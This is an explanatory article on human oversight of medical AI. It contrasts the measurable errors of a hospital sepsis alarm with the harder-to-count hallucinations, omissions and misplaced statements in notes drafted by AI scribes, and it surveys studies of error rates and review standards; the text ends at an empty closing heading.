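# Human oversight of generative AI in medicine: finding errors and judging their clinical significance

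## Checking a prediction and checking generated text

Human oversight of medical AI means that a clinician checks what an AI system produces before it affects a patient. What the clinician checks depends on the kind of system. A predictive system returns a score, label or alert from a fixed set of possible outputs, such as a patient's risk of a fall or of readmission. A generative system composes new content, so nobody can list its possible outputs in advance. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* cites scribes that draft visit notes, billing code suggestions and draft messages to patients as examples of generative AI. Generative systems for text are usually large language models (LLMs), which write by predicting text piece by piece.

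According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025), health care professionals bear most of the burden of decision and the risk of harm when generative tools are used. Clinicians who receive a predictive alert also have to decide what to do about it. Both safeguards are called "human review", but checking a prediction and checking generated text are different activities. A hospital sepsis alarm helps show the difference, because several research groups have measured how it fails.

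### A sepsis alarm and its four outcomes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict it, and hundreds of hospitals went on to use the program. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with static coefficients, meaning that it gave fixed weights to items from the patient's record and combined them into a score. Staff got an alert when the score passed a threshold.

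In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation (a test by people other than the developer) of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered more than 38,000 hospitalizations. About 7% of them involved sepsis, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that the system raised an alert for 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and no alert for 83% of the other patients (its specificity).

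In 1,000 such admissions, 70 patients have sepsis and 930 do not. The system correctly raises an alert for 33% of the 70 and wrongly raises one for 17% of the 930.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 caught | 158 false alarms | 181 |
| No alert | 47 missed | 772 rightly silent | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The table's figures are consistent with the other published figures. The study reported alerts on 18% of patients and sepsis in 12% of those with an alert, and the table gives 18% and just under 13%.

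A nurse who receives one of the 181 alerts only has to decide whether to act on it, and she can do that without studying the model. She goes to the bedside, and a doctor may order a lactate test, blood cultures or antibiotics. Roughly one in eight of these patients has sepsis or will develop it during the stay. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports this as eight patients evaluated for each case found, counting only the first alert per patient. If staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis that develops within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, Patient Safety Solutions reports.

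Researchers can fill in all four cells of the table because the system has few possible outputs and the patient's outcome can be established later. For each admission, the system either raised an alert or did not, and researchers can apply a definition of sepsis to the finished record to determine whether the patient developed it.

The score is also a number, so a hospital can move the threshold and recount the errors from the same data. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed cases. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's objection that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to inflate the false positives. That is correct, but the team's threshold, a score of 6, was within the range Epic itself recommended. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the area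 under the curve (AUC), which measures how often a septic patient gets a higher score than a non-septic one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, and the Michigan team found 63%.

When a model ranks patients well enough, choosing a threshold means deciding whether to accept more missed cases or more false alarms. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, an emergency department had already tried an alerting tool that produced so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged from it. The team wanted its next model to reach 80% sensitivity, but chose a cutoff that would limit false alarms for staff and got 76%. They knew this meant missing more cases.

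### What has happened to the model since

The 2021 figures describe the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The second version, released in 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each health system can tune it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. By Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were running it in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

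The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But sites would need different thresholds to catch 60% of septic patients, such as 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 would catch 25 septic patients per 1,000 encounters, miss 16 and raise about 163 false alarms. That is a third of the misses in the table above, for about the same number of false alarms. The comparison is rough because the 2026 study used another definition of sepsis and excluded patients who became septic within the first hour before a blood count was available, since the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of the septic encounters at Michigan.

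### Measured, disputed and still badly overseen

People can disagree about an error rate even when it can be measured. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the 2021 study, objected that such a model predicts the sepsis that clinicians have recognized, at the time they recognize it. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when analysts used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

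The ratio of false to true alerts also depends on the unit of counting. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently over 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse on shift experiences. These disagreements are serious, but the parties can settle most of them by recounting the same stored scores under another rule, which is not as easy with generated text.

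Oversight of predictive systems is still flawed. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. When alerts are mostly false, they wear people out, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recounts that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, weeks into the first wave of COVID-19, after nurses complained of too many. Mirugwe cites a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. Muting alerts also has risks. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that mattered.

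The opposite failing is automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or against contrary evidence. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) notes that decades of research show people to be unreliable supervisors of automation over long periods. With an alarm, automation bias can mean taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the 2021 figures, 47 of the 70 septic patients produced no alert, so a policy that a human must review every alert would not have helped them. Anyone who caught those cases did so by looking at the patient without a prompt.

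### How a language model writes a note

*Generative AI in Medicine* (Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a clinical note to show how generative models differ from predictive ones. A predictive model might take the note as input and predict a label, such as whether the note indicates cancer. A generative model learns the distribution of note text, so it can write new notes.

An LLM generates text one word (strictly, one fragment of a word) at a time. Given the words so far, x₁ to xₙ, it computes a probability for each candidate next word, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). In an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, the words so far include the instructions, the transcript and whatever part of the note already exists. The program picks a word, appends it and repeats the computation until the note ends. Developers train such a model first on a large body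 of text from the Internet, then on examples of instructions with reasonable responses, then on people's choices between pairs of responses. This training makes the text better and usually more accurate, but no step in the word-by-word procedure compares the finished note with what the patient said.

The picking usually involves chance. *Same child, different risk* gives the standard formula, in which zᵢ is the model's raw score for candidate word i and T is a setting called temperature:

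P(xᵢ) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model writing a note has produced the words "takes metformin", a diabetes drug, and has only two possible continuations: "1,000 mg", which is right and has a raw score of 2, and "500 mg", which is wrong and has a raw score of 1. With these invented scores, the model writes the wrong dose about 27 times in 100 at a temperature of 1, about 12 times at 0.5, and less than once at 0.2. A low temperature therefore helps when the right dose has a clearly higher score, but it would do harm if the wrong dose scored higher, because the note would then contain the wrong dose nearly every time.

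Generated text doesn't show how probable each word was, so a "500 mg" that was barely more probable than the alternatives looks the same as one that was far more probable. Printing the probabilities would not be enough, because they measure how well a word continues the text, and a false statement can continue a text very well. Hunton and colleagues point out that LLM outputs typically use confident language even when the model's internal certainty is low, a mismatch with no clear parallel in static risk scores. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, likewise warn that fluent outputs can omit critical alternatives or convey unjustified certainty. A clinician can often tell that a colleague wrote a note in a hurry from a gap, a question mark or an unfinished sentence, whereas generated text is equally polished throughout.

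### The same input, a different output

The first Epic model has fixed coefficients, so it always gives the same score for the same record. An LLM can be non-deterministic, meaning that it can give different outputs for the same input. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* distinguishes repeatability, the agreement of outputs under identical conditions, from reproducibility, their agreement under specified different conditions, such as another user. Lowering the temperature does not guarantee repeatability because, according to *Same child, different risk*, tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can switch a model between two interpretations of nearly equal weight.

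Differences in wording do not always matter, since two notes can differ in every sentence and mean the same thing. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), small models almost always worded their answers differently on a second run, but the similarity in meaning between runs stayed high, at 0.94 to 0.97. Shifts in phrasing and emphasis were a greater danger than outright contradiction. This is somewhat reassuring, but these scores are averages over whole answers, which can stay high even when one dose or one "no" changes.

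*Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports such changes across three runs on the same knee-replacement cases. The runs scored about equally well overall, but any two disagreed on 14 to 20 of 408 individual classifications. According to *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, this can happen when one word with a slightly different meaning influences the words after it and sends the text in another direction.

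*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compares repeated runs of one prompt on Claude Opus 5.5, a current commercial model. The question was whether a study of glucose meters had used at least two meters and taken at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Of five runs on one day, two cited the same document but relied on different studies within it and gave opposite answers. In the other three, the answer was that this could not be determined. The experiment measured consistency in regulatory document review, not patient care, and did not establish which answer was right. A reviewer who saw only one of the five outputs would not have known that the runs disagreed.

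Generative AI is non-deterministic, so it may write different notes from the same consultation, as two specialists might. Checking one draft therefore does not verify the next. If a clinician dislikes a draft and asks for a new one, she has to verify everything again. A hospital that tests the software on a hundred consultations cannot assume that running it again on one of them will produce the same errors. The hospital learns only an error rate for the version it tested, and vendors may release updates that users cannot see.

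### Many claims in one output

Here is an invented note of the kind an AI scribe might draft:

> 58-year-old man with three weeks of chest tightness on climbing stairs, relieved by rest. Denies shortness of breath. Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily. Past history: diabetes, heart attack. Plan: exercise test, start aspirin 81 mg.

This short note reads well, and nothing in it is medically odd. But it makes about fifteen separate claims, including the age, duration, drug and dose, and each could be wrong while the rest are right. A sepsis alert gives the reviewer only one claim to check. If every claim had a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a note with fifteen claims would contain at least one error 14% of the time, and a note with forty claims 33% of the time. Real errors surely cluster, so the exact figures mean little, but a note with more claims is clearly more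 likely to contain an error.

Now suppose the recording of the visit shows that nobody asked about shortness of breath, that the patient takes 1,000 mg of metformin, that it was his father who had the heart attack, and that the patient mentioned he had fainted on the stairs last week. The note then has four errors, each of a different type.

The denial of shortness of breath is a hallucination, content that the source does not support. The source is whatever the output should be faithful to. For a visit note, it is mainly the conversation; for other outputs, it may be the patient's record, an image or the medical evidence. The metformin dose is a wrong detail, a fact in the source that the note alters. It could also be called a hallucination, since the source does not support "500 mg" either, so counts of hallucinations will depend on whether they include wrong details. The father's heart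 attack is misplaced text, a true statement placed where it means something false. The fainting is an omission, information in the source that the output should contain but does not. These four names are working labels; the National Academy of Medicine writes of "errors, omissions, and fabrications".

The types differ in how a reviewer could find them. A clinician who knows that the patient never had a heart attack may spot the misplaced text by reading the note. To find the wrong dose, she has to remember the right one or compare the note with the recording or the prescription. Comparing an output with its source is verification, which is different from reading the output to judge whether it sounds plausible. Verification is slower, but reading for plausibility can miss errors because LLMs are good at producing plausible text. The omission is the hardest of the four to find because no sentence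 in the note is wrong. It resembles the missing alerts for the 47 septic patients, but missed sepsis will become apparent within days, while no one may ever notice that a fainting spell was left out of a note.

The errors also differ in clinical significance, which is whether an error could plausibly change diagnosis, treatment or safety if left uncorrected. The omission is significant because fainting together with chest tightness on exertion can be a sign of a badly narrowed heart valve, in which case the planned exercise test could be dangerous. Writing "nearly a month" instead of "three weeks" would be an error by a strict standard but would change nothing. The type of error doesn't determine its significance, since the invented denial of shortness of breath might be harmless in a note about a sprained wrist, but in this note it removes a symptom that a cardiologist would want to know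 about.

When the clinician signs the note, she becomes responsible for all fifteen claims and for anything the note omits. Auditors and lawmakers have begun to define this responsibility, but the signature does not show whether she checked the note or only read it.

### The official comparison, and where it is too neat

The National Academy of Medicine, which advises the American public and government on health, has compared predictive and generative AI. Both need checks for bias, monitoring for declining performance, attention to their effects on society, compliance with regulation, and feedback from users. Predictive systems produce quantities, so assessors can use measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of alerts that are true) and recall (another name for sensitivity). The Academy regards the quality of generated content as subjective and dependent on context, and focuses on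 coherence, relevance and hallucinations. Assessors can find bias in a predictive system by comparing statistics across groups of patients, but bias in generated text may lie in its tone or framing. Accuracy figures also show when a predictive system is declining, whereas assessors need to read generated text frequently to detect a decline.

The contrast is useful but oversimplifies both sides. It describes monitoring predictive systems as relatively "straightforward", which is hard to reconcile with a sepsis model that ran in hundreds of hospitals before outsiders found that it missed two in three cases. Baydili and colleagues are more cautious about predictive systems. They say the value of a prediction depends on the patient population, the threshold, the calibration (whether predicted risks match observed ones) and the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

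"Subjective" is also a poor word for much of what goes wrong in a generated note. Whether the man takes 500 or 1,000 mg is a matter of fact. It is hard to check because someone has to look up each claim in every note, and no later event will show whether it was right. Whether the note should have mentioned the fainting takes more judgement, but most doctors would agree even on that.

### What remains after review

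A simple sum helps to compare such different cases. For each type of error i, let fᵢ be how often it occurs per output, sᵢ how severe its consequences are if it stands, and mᵢ the share of such errors that the reviewer misses. Then

remaining harm = Σᵢ fᵢ × sᵢ × mᵢ

This is a simplification for comparison, not a published standard. It reduces severity to one number and leaves out both the time review takes and the system's benefits. It also treats the three terms as independent, which they may not be. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in fifty notes probably reads the next one less closely, so a fall in f could raise m.

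Even so, the sum guards against the common mistake of judging a system by f alone. In an invented example, 100 notes contain 20 hallucinations of severity 1, of which the reviewer misses a quarter, and 5 omissions of severity 4, of which she misses four fifths. The hallucinations leave 20 × 1 × 0.25 = 5 units of harm and the omissions leave 5 × 4 × 0.8 = 16, for a total of 21. A vendor who halved the number of hallucinations would reduce the total to 18.5, but a hospital could reduce it to 15, without changing the software, by helping its reviewers find half of the omissions.

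Researchers can estimate a fair part of the sum for the sepsis alarm. The table gives f for missed cases and for false alarms. They can also approximate m, because orders are timestamped. Wong and colleagues used the time of the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body culture to mark when clinicians recognized sepsis themselves. Severity is harder to measure, though hospitals record deaths and length of stay.

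For generated text, nobody knows any of the three terms well. Studies of AI scribes measure f, but the result depends on what the assessors agree to count as an error. Evaluation of generative AI in health remains largely unstandardized, according to *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, which cites a review of 519 studies with widely varying methods. The severity of an error depends on the patient, as in the shortness of breath example. The share of errors that reviewers miss is the hardest term to measure, because errors that nobody notices are not recorded. Measuring it requires planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the physician misses, as researchers have done with draft replies to patients.

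## AI scribe notes: counting errors and grading their importance

An AI scribe's draft becomes part of the patient's record once a clinician signs it, so hospitals and clinicians want to know how often the drafts are wrong. Published error rates range from about 1% to more than 95%, partly because some studies count errors by sentence, others by claim or whole note. Much of the remaining variation comes from the review standard, the rule reviewers use to decide what counts as an error.

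### Checking notes sentence by sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared notes with transcripts one sentence at a time. The transcripts came mainly from PriMock, a public collection of mock primary care consultations between clinicians and actors. The team ran 18 experiments on 25 transcripts each, changing the prompt or the sequence of steps each time. This produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. They tested only OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

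Fifty doctors were paid £5 a note to check the notes. Two of them compared each note with its transcript, marking hallucinated sentences in the note and clinically relevant transcript sentences that the note left out. The software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document, which is help that a clinician signing a note may not have. When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician decided.

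The doctors found hallucinations in 191 note sentences (1.47%) and marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omissions. There were about nine omitted sentences for every hallucinated one, but the omission rate is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate because one is a share of transcript sentences and the other a share of note sentences. A transcript averaged 110 sentences, and many sentences in a conversation, such as greetings, repetitions and small talk, don't belong in a note. Counting them in the denominator lowers the omission rate.

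### How the team graded severity

The doctors graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise, which is close to the definition of clinical significance given earlier. They graded 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major (44%), but only 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%). Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true per error. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a reviewer who looked only for invented content would miss most of the major errors.

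For major errors, the team also assessed risk by combining likelihood with consequence, a method modelled on medical device certification. Likelihood depends on how often an error appeared per 25 notes. Below 1% is very low, 10 to 60% is medium and above 90% is very high. Consequence depends on the potential harm and how many patients it could affect. Inconvenience to one patient is minor, the death of one patient is major, and the deaths of several are catastrophic. A grid assigns a risk level to each combination.

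The invented note in the previous section omitted a fainting spell. The consequence of this omission is major if the planned exercise test could kill the patient, and the likelihood is low if omissions of this kind appeared in 2 of 25 notes (8%).

The grid separates a rare deadly error from a common trivial one, which a plain error rate cannot do. But its bands are so wide that an error cut from 50% of notes to 15% would stay in the medium band. The grid also covers only the likelihood that an error appears in a draft. It leaves out the share of errors that reviewers miss, which is needed along with frequency and severity to work out the remaining harm.

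### What 1.47% means for a whole note

Clinicians sign whole notes, so the calculation for the fifteen claims in the invented note applies here too. The notes in this study averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently of one another, the share of 30-sentence notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

Major hallucinations made up 84 of the 12,999 sentences, or 0.65%, and the same calculation gives 18% of notes.

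The true shares of affected notes are lower because hallucinations cluster, so the same total falls in fewer notes. In one experiment, the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. It produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. If those notes were of average length, the other 17 experiments had a rate of about 1.1% per sentence, and the calculation gives 29% of notes instead of 36%. Hallucinations probably cluster within notes as well, since a model that gets a drug wrong may repeat the mistake in both the medication list and the plan.

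The failed experiment also shows that an update can increase hallucinations. An experiment with a more conventional prompt had produced 9, and a plausible change to the workflow produced six times as many. The team discovered the increase only because doctors checked the new notes against the transcripts.

Other changes helped. One series of prompts reduced major omissions from 61 to none, and the last prompt produced two major hallucinations in 25 notes, so at most 8% of those notes had a major error. That is encouraging, but with only 25 notes, the true rate of major omissions could still be above 10%. The team also compared successive prompts on the same transcripts, so the last prompt may work better on those consultations than on new ones.

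The 1.47% rate pools 18 experiments, apparently including one that started from a deliberately bad note and one in which clinicians wrote the notes, so it does not describe any product. All the authors were employees of Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts, and two of them scored how much harm the errors could do.

### A census of three products

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. They ran 142 consultations through the scribes and obtained 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. The consultations were 57 PriMock recordings, 45 simulated American encounters and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. Scribes B and C processed replayed audio, while Scribe A received transcripts and generated two notes for each.

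The team looked for errors in two stages. In the first, called discovery, a language model (Claude Opus 5) went through every note twelve times. It checked for one known kind of failure, such as a wrong dose, in each of eleven passes, and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated the importance of each. The 5,898 rated high or medium went on to the second stage.

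In that stage, adversarial verification, two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, reviewed each candidate error with the full note and transcript. The team instructed both to reject the candidate if they could defend doing so. A candidate counted as an error if both models upheld it. If they split, a third model decided. The panel upheld 618 candidates, about one in ten.

These 618 findings fell in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Some are duplicates, because two passes could find the same mistake, and the team estimates that they represent about 265 distinct errors. The errors cluster here too. If 265 errors were scattered at random over 565 notes, about 37% of the notes would contain at least one, compared with the 31.3% observed.

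None of the products had access to a patient record, which explains some of the findings. When a name was inaudible, the software often supplied one, and it once named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. When a patient said that a pain had started "yesterday", a note could give a calendar date calculated from the day of the test. A scribe connected to a hospital's records might avoid these errors. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%.

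Other errors are harder to excuse:

- During a telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient now but could not. The draft contained a physical examination describing the patient's rash. The panel upheld errors of this type in ten consultations.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and the draft listed an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.
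- A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day. The draft gave 500 mg up to four times daily, which is half the dose.
- A clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately corrected himself or herself and chose a wrist brace instead. The draft said that the thumb splint had been applied.

The last error fits none of the four types described earlier. The splint came up in the conversation, so it was not fabricated, but the clinician withdrew it a moment later. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "thumb" would find apparent support for the error.

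### Did clinicians agree with the panel?

Error counts made by language models need a human check. The study's physician author reviewed 30 candidate errors, of which the panel had upheld 21 and rejected nine, without knowing the panel's decisions. The physician judged 20 of the 21 upheld candidates to be genuine errors. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study reviewed 16 different candidates and judged all 12 that the panel had upheld to be genuine.

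This is good evidence that most of the 618 findings are real. But the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. These 13 came from candidates the panel had rated important, so they are not typical of the thousands it rejected, but they suggest that the panel rejects some errors a doctor would count.

Between them, the clinicians accepted 45 of 46 candidates. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly all the flags were correct or that clinicians tend to accept whatever someone has flagged. The second would be a form of automation bias among the clinicians reviewing the flags.

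### The same errors under two instructions

The team then measured how much the count depended on its method. It had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same, but the instruction changed. The original instruction was to reject a candidate when in doubt or whenever rejection was defensible. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

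In the study, "strict" refers to the original instruction and "lenient" to the new one. Candidates count as errors more easily under the lenient instruction, so the error count is higher.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld, of 1,295 | Share upheld | Notes with an error, of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
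| Full panel, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The instruction multiplied the number of upheld candidates by 8.5. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 on its own flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Using a second model and a tiebreak changed the share upheld by only one percentage point.

The 27.8% and 96.5% figures reflect different standards for counting errors, and neither is the true rate. The lenient instruction resembles a careful doctor's review before signing, and such a doctor would, unsurprisingly, change something in almost every note. The strict instruction selects errors that are hard to dispute. Every candidate error that the panel upheld also survived the lenient review, so both standards include the clearest errors and differ in how many of the less clear ones they count.

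In a smaller check, the team had GPT-5.5 classify the reasons the panel had rejected 40 proposed omissions. In 26 cases the missing fact was not important enough or did not belong in such a note, and in ten it appeared elsewhere in the note. Three rejections looked mistaken. In the remaining case, the transcript did not contain the fact at all. GPT-5.5 had been a member of the panel, so it was partly checking its own judgments, but a physician given ten sampled rejections could judge eight and agreed with the panel on all of them.

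Most of these rejected omissions, then, were real absences, which the panel rejected because of a judgement about significance or about where in the note a fact belongs. Similarly, the panel upheld 32% of the candidates about doses and measured values, which a reviewer can check against the transcript, but only 6% of those from the pass that looked for omissions, which require a view of what the note should contain. The panel and the lenient reviewer differed most on text under the wrong heading. In the sample, the panel upheld 4.3% of these candidates and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

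This affects which type of error seems most common. Omissions make up 23% of the errors the panel upheld, but between 54% and 86% of those found by human reviewers in three earlier audits, which Fox and colleagues compare with their own. The products and consultations also differed, but a hospital that relied only on the strict count might tell its doctors to watch for wrong doses and say little about missing facts.

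Fox and his co-authors work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its commercial products in the measurements and have published their prompts and findings, but their advice that buyers ask how an error rate was produced helps the market for such tools. They also ran the panel only once, so nobody knows how much its count would vary on a second run.

### When an inference counts as an error

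When doctors write notes, they translate what patients say into medical terms and draw conclusions, so a reviewer has to decide how much of this the transcript supports. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured how much that decision matters. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

In one study, researchers generated notes from 100 transcripts and had an LLM judge, a language model used to find errors in another model's output, check each claim. The first version of the judge flagged every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly. The second version accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and conclusions that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and it could look up medical terms in a knowledge base. The average share of claims flagged fell from 35.2% with the first version to 9.1% with the second.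 Human annotators flagged 10.4%. These are shares of claims, so they can't be compared with the shares of notes in the census.

Some of the claims the first judge flagged were clearly not errors, and an error rate that includes them is useless to a clinician. In one transcript, a patient said he took Zestril, and the note listed lisinopril, which is the same drug. He also described pain "after I eat", which the note called postprandial.

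Other cases are less clear. The second judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, although the doctor in the transcript mentions no vital signs. If this had been a telephone call, the same phrase would have been an invented examination of the kind that Fox and colleagues count as a serious failure. The judge accepted a plan to consider referral to a gastroenterologist because guidelines recommend it, but the doctor had not mentioned a referral. It may be good medicine, but the doctor who signs the note would be recording a plan she never made, and a colleague who read it later might assume she had discussed it with the patient.

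The second judge's average was close to the human average. The company presents this as evidence that the new standard is right, but two reviewers can each flag 10% of claims without flagging the same ones. The second judge still had to reject any drug, dose or test without a basis in the transcript, and both versions of the judge flagged an invented family history of colorectal cancer.

Asking more clinicians does not settle which errors are genuine either. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026) in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In a second paper from Bergman's group, all of whose authors are affiliated with the vendor under evaluation, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians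 working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The two percentages alone don't establish whether the automated reviewer was too severe or the clinicians missed errors in about three-quarters of the affected notes.

### Errors that doctors found in their own notes

The GPT-4 experiments and the census both used simulated consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with real patients at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts themselves. They reported whether each draft contained an error and, on a scale from 0 to 5, how dangerous the error would be if left uncorrected.

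The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe misreported something from the visit, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. Most errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that the physician rated 4 or 5, meaning a serious or imminent risk of harm. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, the 31 physicians received about 400 drafts with errors this serious in two months.

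The physicians in this study rated the drafts from memory, usually within a few hours of the visit, and did not check them systematically against a recording. They could report only the errors they noticed, so the figures leave out the ones that a signing clinician would miss. The physicians were also early adopters, and most rated fewer drafts than the team had asked for. Their 18% for omissions is close to the 15.4% of notes in which the census found one, but the methods differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

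The severity ratings also depended on who gave them. One physician gave a 3 to a draft that wrongly said a patient was taking methadone, and another gave a 4 to the false statement about diabetes. A doctor about to prescribe an opioid might well rate the methadone error higher.

The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The unedited notes may have been correct drafts rather than carelessly reviewed ones, since the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. Average changes ranged from 1.9% of the words for one physician to 69.3% for another, and much of that difference may be due to style. A count of edits is poor evidence of verification because it doesn't distinguish a corrected dose from a rephrased sentence.

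### Notes that clinicians write themselves

An error rate for AI notes is hard to interpret without the error rate of the clinician-written notes they replace. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. Their own 450 AI-generated notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omitted sentences, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because a different team produced the earlier ones using a different standard. They also made a fairer, though small, comparison by having clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript. The clinicians' notes contained fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations than the AI-generated ones.

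Larger differences have appeared in both directions. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, a preprint from Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa, compares generated notes with handwritten ones for 49 real encounters. The generated notes scored higher in 48 and tied in one. Moderate to severe errors, including hallucinations, were at least five times as frequent in the handwritten notes.

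A study led by the US Veterans Health Administration had the opposite result. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and had three clinicians per visit write notes from the same recordings. Raters then scored the notes without knowing their origin. According to HealthDay, the human notes scored higher for all five visits, and the widest gap was 43.8 to 20.3 out of 50, for a patient with back pain.

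Differences in the human-written comparison notes probably explain much of the conflict. The doctors in South Africa wrote theirs by hand while they worked. The clinicians in the American study worked from recordings with no patient in front of them, and notes written under such good conditions may be far better than those written in a busy clinic. Some of the American recordings were also made deliberately difficult, with background noise or speakers in masks.

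The American study measured general quality with a version of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire on qualities such as thoroughness and organization. PDQI-9 scores are not error counts and may not be reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a test on 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07. Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* reports that raters of 84 pairs of notes could not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Suki sells a scribe and has an interest in how buyers score its notes, but its finding fits the weak agreement among Bergman's ten clinicians.

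The best comparison would apply one review standard to generated and human notes from the same real visits. One vendor-authored comparison, also cited in the census, came close to this design. It found hallucinations in 31% of the generated notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Physicians rarely invent facts that often, so the reviewers were probably also counting reasonable additions as hallucinations. If so, the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, though it could also change under another standard.

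### What buyers and signing clinicians can conclude

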